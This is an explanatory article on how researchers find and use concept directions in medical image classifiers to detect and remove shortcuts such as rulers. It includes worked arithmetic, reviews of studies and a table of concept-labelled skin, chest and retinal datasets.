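# Concept directions for detection and steering in medical image models

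## What is a concept direction?

A concept direction is a vector inside an image-recognition model that represents something a person can name in a picture, such as the pigment network in a mole or a ruler beside it. Models trained to grade skin lesions, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina usually return a diagnosis without showing what in the image led to it. Researchers can use concept directions to partly fill this gap. In detection, they test whether the model's internal numbers carry information about a concept such as the pigment network. In steering, they change those numbers while the model runs, without retraining it, and observe the effect on the diagnosis.

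### From picture to list of numbers

A typical medical image classifier has two parts. The vision backbone is a large pretrained network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called the representation and written h. The classifier head is a much smaller model that takes h and returns a diagnosis or class.

Many current backbones are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a vector, and pass the vectors through layers that mix information between patches. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied one version of DINOv2, a backbone trained on unlabelled photographs that researchers also apply to medical scans. This version produces 261 vectors per image, each 768 numbers long. To get a single h for the whole image, researchers use either the vector of one extra token that gathers image-wide information or the average of the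 patch vectors (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*). Older convolutional networks average each of their feature maps over the image, and *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a proof of concept for debugging medical imaging models, takes its features from these averages.

The head can be very simple. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for steering image models, uses a frozen backbone and a trained head of only one or two layers. The head receives only h, not the picture, so editing h has the same effect on the diagnosis as switching to a picture that produces the edited values.

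The individual entries of h can rarely be interpreted by themselves, because an entry may be high for several unrelated things and a visible feature usually affects many entries. Researchers therefore look for combinations of entries, and a direction is a combination with fixed weights.

### Scores and edits

The list of numbers h can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per number. A concept direction v is a vector of length 1 in that space. The detection score of an image is the dot product v·h, which is calculated by multiplying the matching entries of v and h and adding up the results. A high score counts as evidence that the concept is present.

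For example, if h = (2, 1) and the direction for "ruler" is v = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0.

Whether 2.0 is high depends on what other images score. Suppose three photographs with a ruler score 2.0, 1.4 and 0.6, and three without one score 1.1, 0.3 and −0.2. Pairing each ruler photograph with each of the others gives nine pairs, and the ruler photograph scores higher in eight of them (the exception is 0.6 against 1.1). That share, 8/9 or about 0.89, is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that a random image with the concept scores above a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1.0 means that every image with the concept scores above every image without it. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it involves no cut-off. A yes-or-no decision still requires one, and a cut-off of 1.0 on these six images would miss one ruler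 and raise one false alarm.

Steering changes h before the head receives it, and it comes in two forms:

- Addition replaces h with h + αv, where α is a number the researcher chooses. With α = 1 the example becomes (2.6, 1.8), and its score rises to 3.0. Because v has length 1, the score always moves by exactly α. A negative α pushes the concept down.
- Projection removal replaces h with h − (v·h)v. It subtracts all of h that lies along v. The example becomes (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), and its score is 0.

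Addition shifts every image by the same amount, while removal shifts each image by its own score, so that every image ends with a score of zero. Removal also alters images that never had a ruler, unless their score was already zero. If the head then misclassifies some of those images, Zaigrajew and colleagues call the lost accuracy "collateral damage".

An edit along v also unintentionally changes the scores for other concepts whose directions overlap with v. Suppose the direction for "pigment network" is (1, 0). Removing the ruler then lowers the image's pigment network score from 2.0 to 0.8. This overlap between directions is usually called entanglement.

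### Where the idea comes from

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced the current form of the idea in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. They started from the observation that image models operate on pixel values, while people think in terms of stripes, colours and lesions. In their method, the user defines a concept by collecting pictures of it (30 from a search engine were enough in some cases). The method compares the network's activations for those pictures with its activations for random ones, and takes the vector perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. They called this vector a concept activation vector (CAV), a name many papers still use. An early application was to a model that grades diabetic eye disease. The underlying intuition is older, as researchers working on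 word embeddings had reported in 2013 that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman".

### The hypothesis behind the arithmetic

You can compute the formulas above for any vector. Kim and colleagues warned that even a randomly chosen set of images yields a CAV. The vector v can mean "ruler" only if the backbone represents that concept as a direction in its activation space. Researchers call the idea that models represent concepts this way the linear representation hypothesis.

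*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family". *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) adopts a definition based on counterfactual pairs, such as two images that differ only in whether the ruler is there. The concept is linear if the two representations in every such pair differ by a multiple of the same vector v, whatever else the images show. A stricter version requires the same multiple every time. Another version, popular with people who train sparse autoencoders (networks that learn a large dictionary of directions without concept labels), treats the representation h as a sum of a few nearly perpendicular directions, each with a meaning a person would recognise. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that a dictionary can satisfy the mathematical part of that definition and still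 contain directions with no recognisable meaning.

Researchers dispute most versions of the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak form, that they represent some features this way. The strong form is false on present evidence. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because it allows for features that are not directions. In vision, Fel and colleagues started from the linear hypothesis but came to doubt it. The geometry they found in DINOv2 suggested to them that a concept may be a bounded region around a few typical examples. If so, moving h far enough along a line would take it outside the concept.

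Sonthalia and colleagues ran the most direct test on image models, using 46 backbones and ten concepts, none of them medical. They sorted the images for each concept into kinds, which for "clean to dirty" were carpets, kitchens, pools and rooms. Real photographs almost never come in exact counterfactual pairs, so they matched clean images to dirty ones with similar representations and tested whether the differences pointed the same way. Within one kind of image, the differences agreed more than chance in 99.1% of tests. A direction found on one kind beat chance on another kind in only 52.2% of tests, and this rate ranged from 18.3% for "dry to wet" to 99.3% for "dog to horse". Agreement above chance can still be weak. In one conventionally trained backbone, the average cosine between the differences and their common direction was around 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of about 60 degrees.

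If medical images behave the same way, a ruler direction found on close-ups taken through a dermatoscope (a skin magnifier) may not work on phone photographs of the same moles, and only a test on those photographs would show whether it does. The *SWORDBENCH* results are somewhat encouraging for skin images, because linear classifiers detected concepts as well as nonlinear ones did. However, that comparison covered only four artefacts and tested only detection.

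Lee and colleagues conclude that "is the hypothesis true?" is a badly formed question. A claim can be tested once it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the set of images. The result can depend on how the feature is defined. For example, in a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white with 62–75% accuracy, but "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy.

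### Signs and artefacts

A concept in a medical image may be a clinical sign, which should affect the diagnosis, or an acquisition artefact, which comes from how the image was taken and should not.

| Image | Clinical sign | Acquisition artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Skin | pigment network | ruler, gel bubble, dark corner from the lens |
| Chest X-ray | lung opacity (a pale patch where air should be) | the hospital's own left/right marker |
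| Retina | microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel) | glare, uneven lighting |

The border is not always clear. Doctors who grade diabetic eye disease also look for laser scars, as Kim and colleagues note, and these scars are left by earlier treatment.

A safety reviewer wants a model's output to depend on medically relevant features and not on irrelevant ones. A retinal model's output should depend on microaneurysms. If it doesn't, the model's accuracy comes from something else, and the reviewer needs to know what. A skin model's output should not depend on rulers, but it may well do so if doctors tended to measure the lesions that worried them, because rulers and cancer then appear together in the training images. A feature that is predictive in the training data but medically irrelevant is called a shortcut. Shortcuts can inflate accuracy at the hospital that supplied the data and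 fail elsewhere. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier medical image models often became useless at new hospitals, and that some of them relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays.

### Containing, using, changing

Even with a good detection score for "ruler", we need further evidence to claim that the model relies on rulers, and separate evidence to claim that deleting the direction will fix that reliance.

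The easiest claim to establish is that the representation contains the feature. Labelled images and a high AUC on held-out images are enough.

Detecting a feature in the representation does not show that the model uses it. If a head computes the example image's malignancy score as 0.8 times the first number of h minus 0.6 times the second, the score for h = (2, 1) is 1.0. Removing or adding the ruler direction leaves the score at 1.0. A researcher can therefore detect the ruler in the representation even though it has no effect on the diagnosis. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, a developer's own account of a radiology model not cleared for clinical use, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) conclude that reading a finding from the activations is not enough to make it a reliable basis for monitoring or intervention.

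A correlation between the model's outputs and a feature does not show that the model uses the feature either. Janizek and colleagues imagine a model that detects pneumonia from lung opacities alone, and an auditor whose hospital has its marker on most of the pneumonia films. The model's pneumonia predictions will correlate with the marker, so the auditor will report a shortcut that the model does not use. Evidence of use has to come from changing something in the image or in h and observing the output.

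Even when the researcher's direction is exactly right and the head responds to it, projection removal may move the output to the wrong place. Suppose a head's malignancy score is the first number of h, with a cut-off of 1.0. The photograph with the ruler scores 2.0. Suppose the same mole without the ruler has h = (1.4, 0.2), so it scores 1.4 and is still classified as malignant. The ruler added exactly v, but projection removal lowers the score to 0.8, and the head classifies the lesion as benign. The edit removed 2.0 units of v, although the ruler had added only 1.0, because the image without the ruler already contains 1.0 unit of v.

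Addition with α = −1 would have restored 1.4, but choosing that value requires the second photograph, which ordinary clinical archives seldom hold. For the same reason, Zaigrajew and colleagues judge the success of removal only on everyday photographs with an artificial watermark or distortion, for which the clean originals exist. On their skin images, they could measure how well a direction detects an artefact and how much removing the direction damages pictures without the artefact, but not whether removal restores the diagnosis that a clean picture would have received.

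## How is a concept direction found?

Most methods start from the representations of two groups of images, one with the concept and one without. Some compute the direction v by comparing the groups' averages, and others by drawing a boundary between the groups. Sparse autoencoders first learn a dictionary of directions without labels, and the researcher uses labels only to choose among them. The choice of method matters more for steering than for detection, because a vector can sort images almost perfectly and still be the wrong direction for an edit.

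### Differences between averages

The simplest method is the difference of means. The researcher averages h over the images with the concept to get m₊, averages it over the images without the concept to get m₋, and subtracts:

v ∝ m₊ − m₋

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the result by its length gives a v of length 1. If the ruler photographs average (2.2, 1.8) and the others average (1.6, 1.0), the difference is (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1 and is the ruler direction from the earlier examples. Zaigrajew and colleagues also include a version that uses medians, which a few unusual images affect less.

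Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, use a slightly different subtraction. They take the average m of all the images, with and without the concept, and compute

v ∝ m₊ − m

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose what they call a pattern-based direction:

v ∝ Cov(h, y) / Var(y)

Here y is the concept label, for example 1 for "ruler" and 0 for "no ruler". Cov(h, y) is a list with one covariance for each entry of h. Each covariance measures how much its entry rises and falls with the label.

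The three formulas give the same direction when the labels are yes-or-no. This is easiest to see with two groups of equal size:

- For FastCAV, m lies halfway between the group averages, so m₊ − m = (m₊ − m₋)/2. In the ruler example m is (1.9, 1.4), and the subtraction gives (0.3, 0.4), which is half of (0.6, 0.8).
- For the pattern-based direction, the average label is ½, so y − ½ is +½ for one group and −½ for the other. The covariance is therefore ½ × ½(m₊ − m) − ½ × ½(m₋ − m) = ¼(m₊ − m₋). The variance of y is ¼, and the division leaves m₊ − m₋.

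Scaling to length 1 then removes the remaining factor of one half. Unequal group sizes change only that factor, so the direction stays the same. The three methods are the same method when applied to the same representations with the same yes-or-no labels, although Zaigrajew and colleagues list them separately.

### The normal to a classifier's boundary

Kim and colleagues instead take their concept activation vector from a linear classifier, which predicts that the concept is present when w·h + b is above zero. The weights w are a vector with as many entries as h, and b is a single number. The vector w is perpendicular, or "normal", to the boundary where w·h + b equals zero, so v = w/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

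A support vector machine (SVM) chooses w and b to minimise

average of max(0, 1 − t(w·h + b)) + λ‖w‖²

where t is +1 for images with the concept and −1 for the rest. The first term is zero for every image that lies on the correct side with some room to spare. The second term keeps the weights small, and the researcher sets its strength λ. Logistic regression converts w·h + b into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), and chooses the weights that make the true labels as likely as possible, usually with the same penalty on large weights.

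Training either classifier selects w for how well it separates the two groups, so w need not match the direction in which h moves when the concept appears in an image.

### A good detector can be a wrong direction

Suppose h has two entries. A ruler adds s to the first entry only, while brightness, which has nothing to do with rulers, adds d to both:

h = (s + d, d)

The best detector is w = (1, −1), because w·h = s + d − d = s. Subtracting the second entry cancels the brightness d and leaves only the ruler signal s. A detector along (1, 0) would return s + d, so a bright photograph without a ruler (s = 0, d = 3) would score higher than a dim one with a ruler (s = 2, d = 0).

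Adding a ruler to a photograph without one moves its representation h from (d, d) to (s + d, d), which is along (1, 0). The best detector is 45 degrees away from that direction. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) makes the same point about linear models in general, that the weights depend mainly on what they have to cancel and so do not match the signal.

This affects steering. For example, a photograph with s = 2 and d = 1 has the representation (3, 1), which would be (1, 1) without the ruler.

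| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Projection removal along the detector (1, −1), scaled to length 1 | (2, 2) |
| Projection removal along the concept's own direction (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Measure the ruler with (1, −1), then subtract that amount along (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

Removal along the detector leaves half of the ruler in the first entry and moves the other half into the second, which the ruler had not affected before. The detector's score for the result, (2, 2), is zero, so a researcher who checks the edit with the same detector will wrongly conclude that the ruler is gone. Removal along (1, 0) deletes the whole ruler, but also the brightness in the first entry. Only measuring the ruler with the detector and then subtracting that amount along (1, 0) recovers the clean photograph. Steering by addition should also move along (1, 0).

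The researcher can find (1, 0) from data by using the difference of means, provided that bright photographs are equally common in both groups. Another way is to multiply the detector w by the covariance matrix of h. Each entry of the result is the covariance between one entry of h and the detector's score. In the example the score is s, so the entries are Cov(s + d, s) = Var(s) and Cov(d, s) = 0, and the result points along (1, 0). Brain-imaging researchers have used this conversion since Haufe and colleagues published it in 2014, because they faced the same problem. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* notes that a decoder often gives weight to brain regions with no relevant signal to cancel noise they share with other regions. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* calls the detector a backward model, from data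 to cause, and the converted version a forward model, from cause to data.

Pahde and colleagues tested whether the distinction matters in real networks. To create concepts whose true direction they could compute, they pasted timestamps into skin images, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and rendered artificial birds with and without a given part. The true direction is the difference between the representations of each pair of images, with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on all three image sets, the pattern-based direction was closer to the true one than the SVM's was, although the SVM had the higher AUC. They therefore recommend classifier weights for deciding whether a concept is present, and pattern-based directions for uses that depend on where v points, such as correcting shortcuts. The comparison does not cover clinical signs such as a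 pigment network, which cannot be added to a photograph as cleanly as a timestamp.

Classifier weights also depend on the units of h. When Pahde and colleagues multiplied the values along the concept's axis by 1,000 in a two-dimensional simulation, the classifier's weight on that axis became tiny, and its direction turned away from the concept. Rescaling the entries of h before training reduces this problem, but researchers often skip that step.

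The two kinds of vector can also be similar. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with SVM directions in networks trained on everyday photographs, and the average cosine between them was 0.81 to 0.90, depending on the network. They explain the similarity using Fisher's discriminant, a standard linear classifier with weights Σ⁻¹(m₊ − m₋), where Σ describes how h scatters within each group. If h scatters equally in every direction, Σ⁻¹ only rescales the difference of means, so detector and direction point the same way. In the brightness example, h scatters mostly along (1, 1), so the two vectors point in different directions.

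### Features that come in degrees

Some clinical features vary by degree rather than being present or absent. For instance, pathologists give breast tumours with larger cell nuclei a higher grade. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (2019) uses linear regression to find directions for such features. Each image j has a measurement cⱼ, such as the area of its nuclei, and the researcher chooses w and b to minimise the sum of (cⱼ − w·hⱼ − b)² over all images. The direction v is w scaled to length 1, and images with larger nuclei should score higher along it.

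This regression predicts the measurement from h, so it has the same weakness as a classifier. If s is the nucleus area and d is the darkness of the stain, the best fit in the two-entry example is again (1, −1). The formula Cov(h, c)/Var(c) instead estimates how much each entry of h changes when the area grows by one unit, which gives (1, 0) here. Pahde and colleagues tested this formula only with yes-or-no labels and left other kinds to future research. Both methods assume that equal increases in area move h by equal steps along a straight line.

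### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary from the representations of unlabelled images. It has three parts:

1. The encoder computes z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc). Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The list z is usually much longer than h.
2. The sparsity rule keeps most of z at zero. A TopK rule keeps the k largest activations and deletes the others. The original version instead adds a penalty on the total activation during training.
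3. The decoder computes a reconstruction ĥ = W_dec z = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where dₖ is column k of the matrix W_dec.

Training adjusts the two matrices until ĥ is as close to h as the sparsity rule allows. Zaigrajew and colleagues make z 32 times as long as h and use k = 64. A representation of 768 numbers therefore gets 24,576 features, of which at most 64 are active for any image.

Suppose the dictionary contains d₁ = (0.6, 0.8), which responds to rulers, and d₂ = (1, 0), which responds to pigment networks. A photograph with h = (2.2, 1.6) then has the code z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1, because 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (1, 0) = (2.2, 1.6). Subtracting the ruler feature's contribution, 2d₁, leaves (1, 0), which is the pigment network's full contribution. Projection removal along d₁ would subtract 2.6d₁ instead, because the pigment network also adds to the score along d₁, and would leave (0.64, −0.48). Working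 with the code can therefore avoid some entanglement, but only if the dictionary contains these two features.

The 24,576 features are unlabelled, so the researcher uses the labelled images again to find which one responds to rulers. The researcher can compare each feature's average activation in the two groups, compute each feature's AUC, or fit a logistic regression to z with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Each approach gives feature weights w_z, and the direction is v ∝ W_dec w_z. If only feature k has a nonzero weight, v is dₖ.

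If w_z is the difference between the groups' average activations and the researcher keeps every feature, decoding it gives the difference between the average reconstructions, because the decoder is linear. Apart from reconstruction error, this is the same as the difference of means. Any real gain over that method therefore has to come from discarding features. Sparse activation steering, one of the methods Zaigrajew and colleagues include, drops features that are active in both groups, on the assumption that they represent shared context, such as skin, rather than the concept.

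Another method in the same collection builds v from encoder rows instead of decoder columns. An encoder row is the vector used to read a feature from h, while a decoder column is the vector the feature adds to h. The two can differ for the same reason that (1, −1) differs from (1, 0), so the decoder column is the more natural choice for an edit.

Chiaburu and colleagues tested their warning that SAE features may have no recognisable meaning. They trained three types of SAE on patch vectors from three backbones and three sets of everyday photographs. The SAEs reconstructed the vectors well, with R² between 0.89 and 0.99 (1 is perfect). The researchers then divided each image into 16 tiles and used a captioning model to describe each tile. A language model received the captions and activations from five images that strongly activated a feature, and named what they had in common. It then predicted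 the feature's activation on each tile of ten other images, using only that name and the tiles' captions. The correlation between predicted and actual activations, averaged over features, ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the 27 combinations of SAE, backbone and image set.

Shuffling the captions brought the score in one combination down from 0.35 to about zero, so the score does depend on having the right captions. It is less certain that it measures what a person would understand. In a survey of two features, the language model's scores correlated with those of human participants at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. A low score may also result from the captioning, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge, because a short description of a tile loses detail. The usual substitutes for human judgement are no better, since measures of reconstruction, sparsity, overlap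 between directions and interpretability mostly failed to correlate with one another. Sparser SAEs also tended to have more overlap in their dictionaries, the opposite of what the theory predicts. These results give no reason to trust a feature just because its SAE reconstructs well. A researcher who wants a ruler feature still has to check it on photographs with and without rulers.

### Labels from a vision-language model

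A vision-language model can do the labelling. Models such as CLIP turn pictures and sentences into vectors in a shared space, where a picture lies close to the sentences that describe it. The researcher writes "a skin lesion next to a ruler", computes the cosine between that sentence's vector and the vector of every unlabelled photograph, and treats the highest-scoring photographs as positives and the lowest-scoring ones as negatives. Any of the methods above can then find a direction in the backbone under study, which need not be the vision-language model. Words alone can also define the concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues describe work by Moayeri and colleagues (2023) and Huang and colleagues (2024) that maps a text vector directly into the space of another model.

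The labelling model's mistakes can skew the direction, depending on their kind. If the model mislabels photographs at random, the two groups mix and their averages move closer together, but the line between the averages keeps its direction. If the model labels long dark hairs as rulers, the average of the "ruler" group moves towards hairy skin and v becomes partly a hair direction, which more images won't correct. Pahde and colleagues found that pattern-based directions tolerated labelling errors better than classifier weights did.

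Labels taken from written reports have a similar weakness. In their chest X-ray experiment, Schmalwasser and colleagues used labels from a program that searches radiologists' reports for mentions of each finding. If a radiologist saw a finding but did not write it down, the image can end up among the negatives for that finding.

### Which images, and how many

The negative examples define the concept as much as the positive ones do, so a poor choice of negatives can make the classifier less accurate. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a network to recognise melanoma in skin images and looked for directions for clinical signs that dermatologists had labelled as regular, irregular or absent. With random images as negatives, the classifiers for these signs were only 50–65% accurate. With images labelled "absent" as negatives, accuracy rose to 60–75%,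 compared with 80–90% for rulers, dark corners and dark borders.

Despite the improvement, the direction for regular vascular structures (visible blood vessels in the lesion) now had a cosine of 0.11 with irregular vascular structures, its supposed opposite, and zero or less with every other concept. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negative set is the cause. This fits the arithmetic, since m_regular − m_absent and m_irregular − m_absent both point away from the same group and so both partly represent "blood vessels are visible". Nicolson and colleagues concluded that they could not interpret the results for the clinical signs with either choice of negatives.

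Kim and colleagues had already described a partial remedy called a relative CAV. The researcher trains the classifier to distinguish one concept from the other, here regular from irregular vessels, so the resulting direction leaves out whatever the two have in common. It therefore can't be used to detect whether an image contains vessels.

Sample sizes differ widely. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 positive images, twice the 30 that Kim and colleagues sometimes used, and Zaigrajew and colleagues use 500 per group where the data allow it. The recommendation of 60 is based on detection accuracy, which stayed high with 60 or more images. A simple calculation suggests that estimating the direction itself may require more. In this example, h has 768 entries with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the concept moves h by 5 units. With n images per group, sampling error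 adds a random vector of length about √(2 × 768/n) to the difference of means.

| Images per group | Angle between estimated and true direction | AUC on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 45° | about 0.99 |
| 500 | about 19° | above 0.999 |

Under these assumptions, 60 images are enough for near-perfect detection, but the estimated direction is still far from the true one. Real representations have correlated noise, so the numbers will differ, but a plateau in accuracy is not evidence that v has converged.

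A more direct check is to repeat the extraction with new negatives and compare the resulting directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues did this 30 times per concept. On a chest X-ray network, the cosine between directions for the same concept averaged 0.79 for FastCAV, 0.46 for SVM and 0.50 for sparse logistic regression. The three methods were about equally accurate (71–72%). Some of the SVM's variation came from randomness in its training procedure rather than from the images. Kim and colleagues also recommend repeating the extraction, typically 500 times, and rejecting a concept if the model's measured response to it isn't consistent.

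### Layer and position

A backbone computes h in many layers, and a researcher can look for v in any of them. Nicolson and colleagues asked whether directions for one concept in two layers can be equivalent. They call v₁ in an earlier layer and v₂ in a later one consistent if adding v₁ early always has the same effect as adding v₂ late:

f(h₁ + v₁) = f(h₁) + v₂ for every image

where f is the part of the network between the two layers. They proved that this requires f to be linear apart from a component that repeats exactly every v₁, which is very unlikely in a trained network. The ReLU function shows why. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output from 2 to 3, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves the output at 0, so the same early step produces different late steps.

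Tests in different layers can disagree. Nicolson and colleagues used the TCAV score, which is the share of a class's images for which a tiny step along v raises that class's output. They built Elements, a set of images of coloured, textured shapes, so that they would know which concepts each class depended on. Classifiers for "cross" were over 93% accurate in every layer, yet judging by the score, crosses appeared to make a certain class more likely in one layer and less likely in the next. Complete disagreement across layers was uncommon, at 5.5% of the combinations of concept and class in Elements and 2.1% in a network trained on photographs. But it affected a result that matters for skin images. In the melanoma network, rulers appeared to increase malignancy predictions in one layer and decrease them in another, although the accuracies of the two ruler directions differed by less than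 one percentage point. Nicolson and colleagues recommend extracting directions in several layers and drawing no conclusion where the layers conflict.

v can also depend on where the concept appears in the image. A convolutional layer produces a grid of vectors, one for each region of the image. Kim and colleagues concatenate these into one long vector h, so v has separate weights for each region. If all the example images have stripes on the left, v will respond to "stripes on the left". To reveal this, Nicolson and colleagues reshape v into the original grid and compute the length of the vector at each location to map where v is sensitive.

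On the melanoma network, the maps for clinical signs were strongest in the centre, where the lesion is, and the early-layer maps for dark corners were strongest in the corners. The map for dark borders was strong only along the top edge. Randomly flipping the example images made the classifier for dark borders more accurate, but the map changed little. Many current systems average the grid into a single short h, which removes the separate weights for each position, so these maps can't be made. Some dependence on position may remain, since Nicolson and colleagues also found preliminary evidence of it in vision transformers.

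### Concepts that occur together

Correlation between concepts affects every method that uses labels. In the example h = (s + d, d), the difference of means is (s, 0) only if the brightness d has the same average in photographs with and without rulers. If photographs with rulers are brighter by an average of e, the difference becomes (s + e, e), and v is partly a brightness direction.

Nicolson and colleagues showed this by training networks on three versions of Elements. When colour and shape were independent, the directions for "red" and "triangle" had no positive overlap. When triangles were the only red shapes, the overlap was small but positive. When red and triangle always occurred together, the directions were nearly the same. Directions for concepts that exclude each other often had negative cosines, so the direction for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

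Even the small overlap led to a misleading TCAV score. In the network for which only triangles could be red, the "red" direction had a high score for the class "striped triangles", which does not depend on colour. Yet the network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it was probably not using colour. Nicolson and colleagues propose checking for overlap rather than correcting it. The researcher computes the cosine between every pair of directions, compares the results with what the concepts mean, and treats a high TCAV score with suspicion if the concept overlaps with another.

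*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) retrains the concept vectors while leaving the backbone unchanged. It adds a penalty for any pair of vectors that is not perpendicular, and a second requirement keeps each vector pointing towards its own concept. Researchers used the resulting directions to add or remove one concept without changing correlated ones.

The second requirement is essential because making two directions perpendicular does not determine which one should change. With "ruler" at (0.6, 0.8) and "pigment network" at (1, 0), a researcher could make the pair perpendicular by moving the ruler direction to (0, 1) or the pigment direction to (0.8, −0.6). If the ruler direction moves to (0, 1), removing it from h = (2, 1) gives (2, 0), and the pigment network score stays at 2.0 instead of falling to 0.8, as it would with the original ruler direction. But if a ruler actually moves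 h along (0.6, 0.8), the edit leaves the 0.6 component in place, and a head that uses the first entry still responds to the ruler.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on why the directions overlap. If the overlap comes from the choice of example images, a perpendicular pair is more accurate. If the backbone itself represents the two concepts with overlapping directions, making them perpendicular protects one concept by removing less of the other. Photographs that show each concept without the other can help distinguish these explanations. If every ruler in a collection lies next to a melanoma, the researcher has to find or make photographs of rulers without melanomas.

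## Which medical image sets have concept labels?

A researcher needs images labelled for a concept, such as "ruler" or "pigment network", to find and test a direction for it. Most public medical archives label images only with diagnoses. Existing concept labels usually cover either clinical signs or acquisition artefacts, and seldom both on the same images. The labels come from a specialist looking at the image, a program searching the written report, a vision-language model, or software that added the concept to the image.

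| Set | Images | What the labels cover | Labeller | Use with concept directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2018 (skin) | 2,594 | Signs: five structures, with outlines. Artefacts: seven | Clinical experts; computer scientists for the artefacts | The trap set in *SWORDBENCH* |
| ISIC 2019 (skin) | 25,331 | Diagnosis only; artefact labels came later | Classifiers trained on ISIC 2018 | Pahde and colleagues' pasted timestamps |
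| Derm7pt (skin) | 1,011 cases | Signs: seven-point checklist | Dermatologists | Concept examples for models trained on other sets |
| PH2 (skin) | 200 | Signs: colours, asymmetry, network, streaks and others | Dermatologists | Small source of examples; external test set |
| SkinCon (skin) | 3,886 | Signs: 48 descriptive terms | Two dermatologists | Examples on ordinary photographs |
| CheXpert (chest) | 224,316 | Signs: 12 findings. Also medical devices and "no finding" | Text-mining program | Concept edits in *Beyond Explanation* |
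| MIMIC-CXR (chest) | 377,110 | The same 14 labels, plus full reports | Text-mining programs | New concepts from the report text |
| VinDr-CXR (chest) | 18,000 | Signs and diagnoses: 28, of which 22 have boxes | 17 radiologists | Expert check on mined labels |
| PadChest (chest) | about 160,000 | Signs: 174 findings | Physicians for 27% of reports, a network for the rest | Rarer findings |
| Pediatric Bone Age (hand) | 14,236 | Age of the bones and sex only | Radiologists | Pahde and colleagues' brightened images |
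| FGADR (retina) | 1,842 with outlines | Signs: six lesion types | Ophthalmologists | Examples for networks that grade eye disease |
| HyperKvasir (gut) | 10,662 with labels | Signs and landmarks: 23 classes | Endoscopists | "Polyp" direction |
| Kvasir-Instrument (gut) | 590 | Instruments only, with outlines | Annotators, with medical review | Examples of instruments |
| CBIS-DDSM (breast X-ray) | 1,566 patients | Signs: shape, margin, type of calcification | Radiologists | Examples of standard breast terms |
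| WBCAtt (blood cells) | 10,298 | Signs: 11 cell attributes | Pathologists | Examples of cell shape and texture |
| OASIS (simulated skin) | 48,642 | Artefacts: five, with outlines | The simulator | Pairs with and without an artefact |

### Skin

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) keeps a public archive of skin images and runs yearly challenges on it. For one part of the 2018 challenge, experts outlined five structures that dermatologists look for: pigment network, negative network (pale lines where the dark ones would be), streaks, milia-like cysts (small whitish dots) and globules. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models*, labelled the same 2,594 images by hand for seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and coloured patches stuck to the skin. ISIC 2018 is unusual in having both kinds of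 label on the same images, so researchers can use it to check whether a direction for "streaks" also responds to rulers.

The outlines are more useful than yes-or-no labels because they show where in the image a direction should respond, their area gives a graded measurement, and researchers can use them to cut out a structure and paste it elsewhere.

ISIC 2019 is almost ten times as large but came with diagnoses only. *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022) trained one classifier per artefact on the 2018 labels and used the seven classifiers to label ISIC 2019. In the 2020 work, classifiers of this kind reached an AUC between 0.85 (gel bubbles) and 0.98 (rulers and patches) on ISIC 2018, but the AUC for rulers dropped to 0.70 on a different collection, the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy. ISIC 2019 includes many photographs from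 a Barcelona hospital, so its inferred labels are probably less accurate than the ISIC 2018 figures suggest.

Derm7pt also comes from the Atlas. Its 1,011 cases usually have both a dermatoscope image and an ordinary photograph, with labels for the seven-point checklist, a scoring scheme for melanoma. Several signs are graded "absent", "regular" or "irregular". Bissoto and colleagues point out that the Atlas is teaching material, with many difficult cases and exceptions to the typical pattern, so its examples of a sign may be less typical than those doctors see in a clinic.

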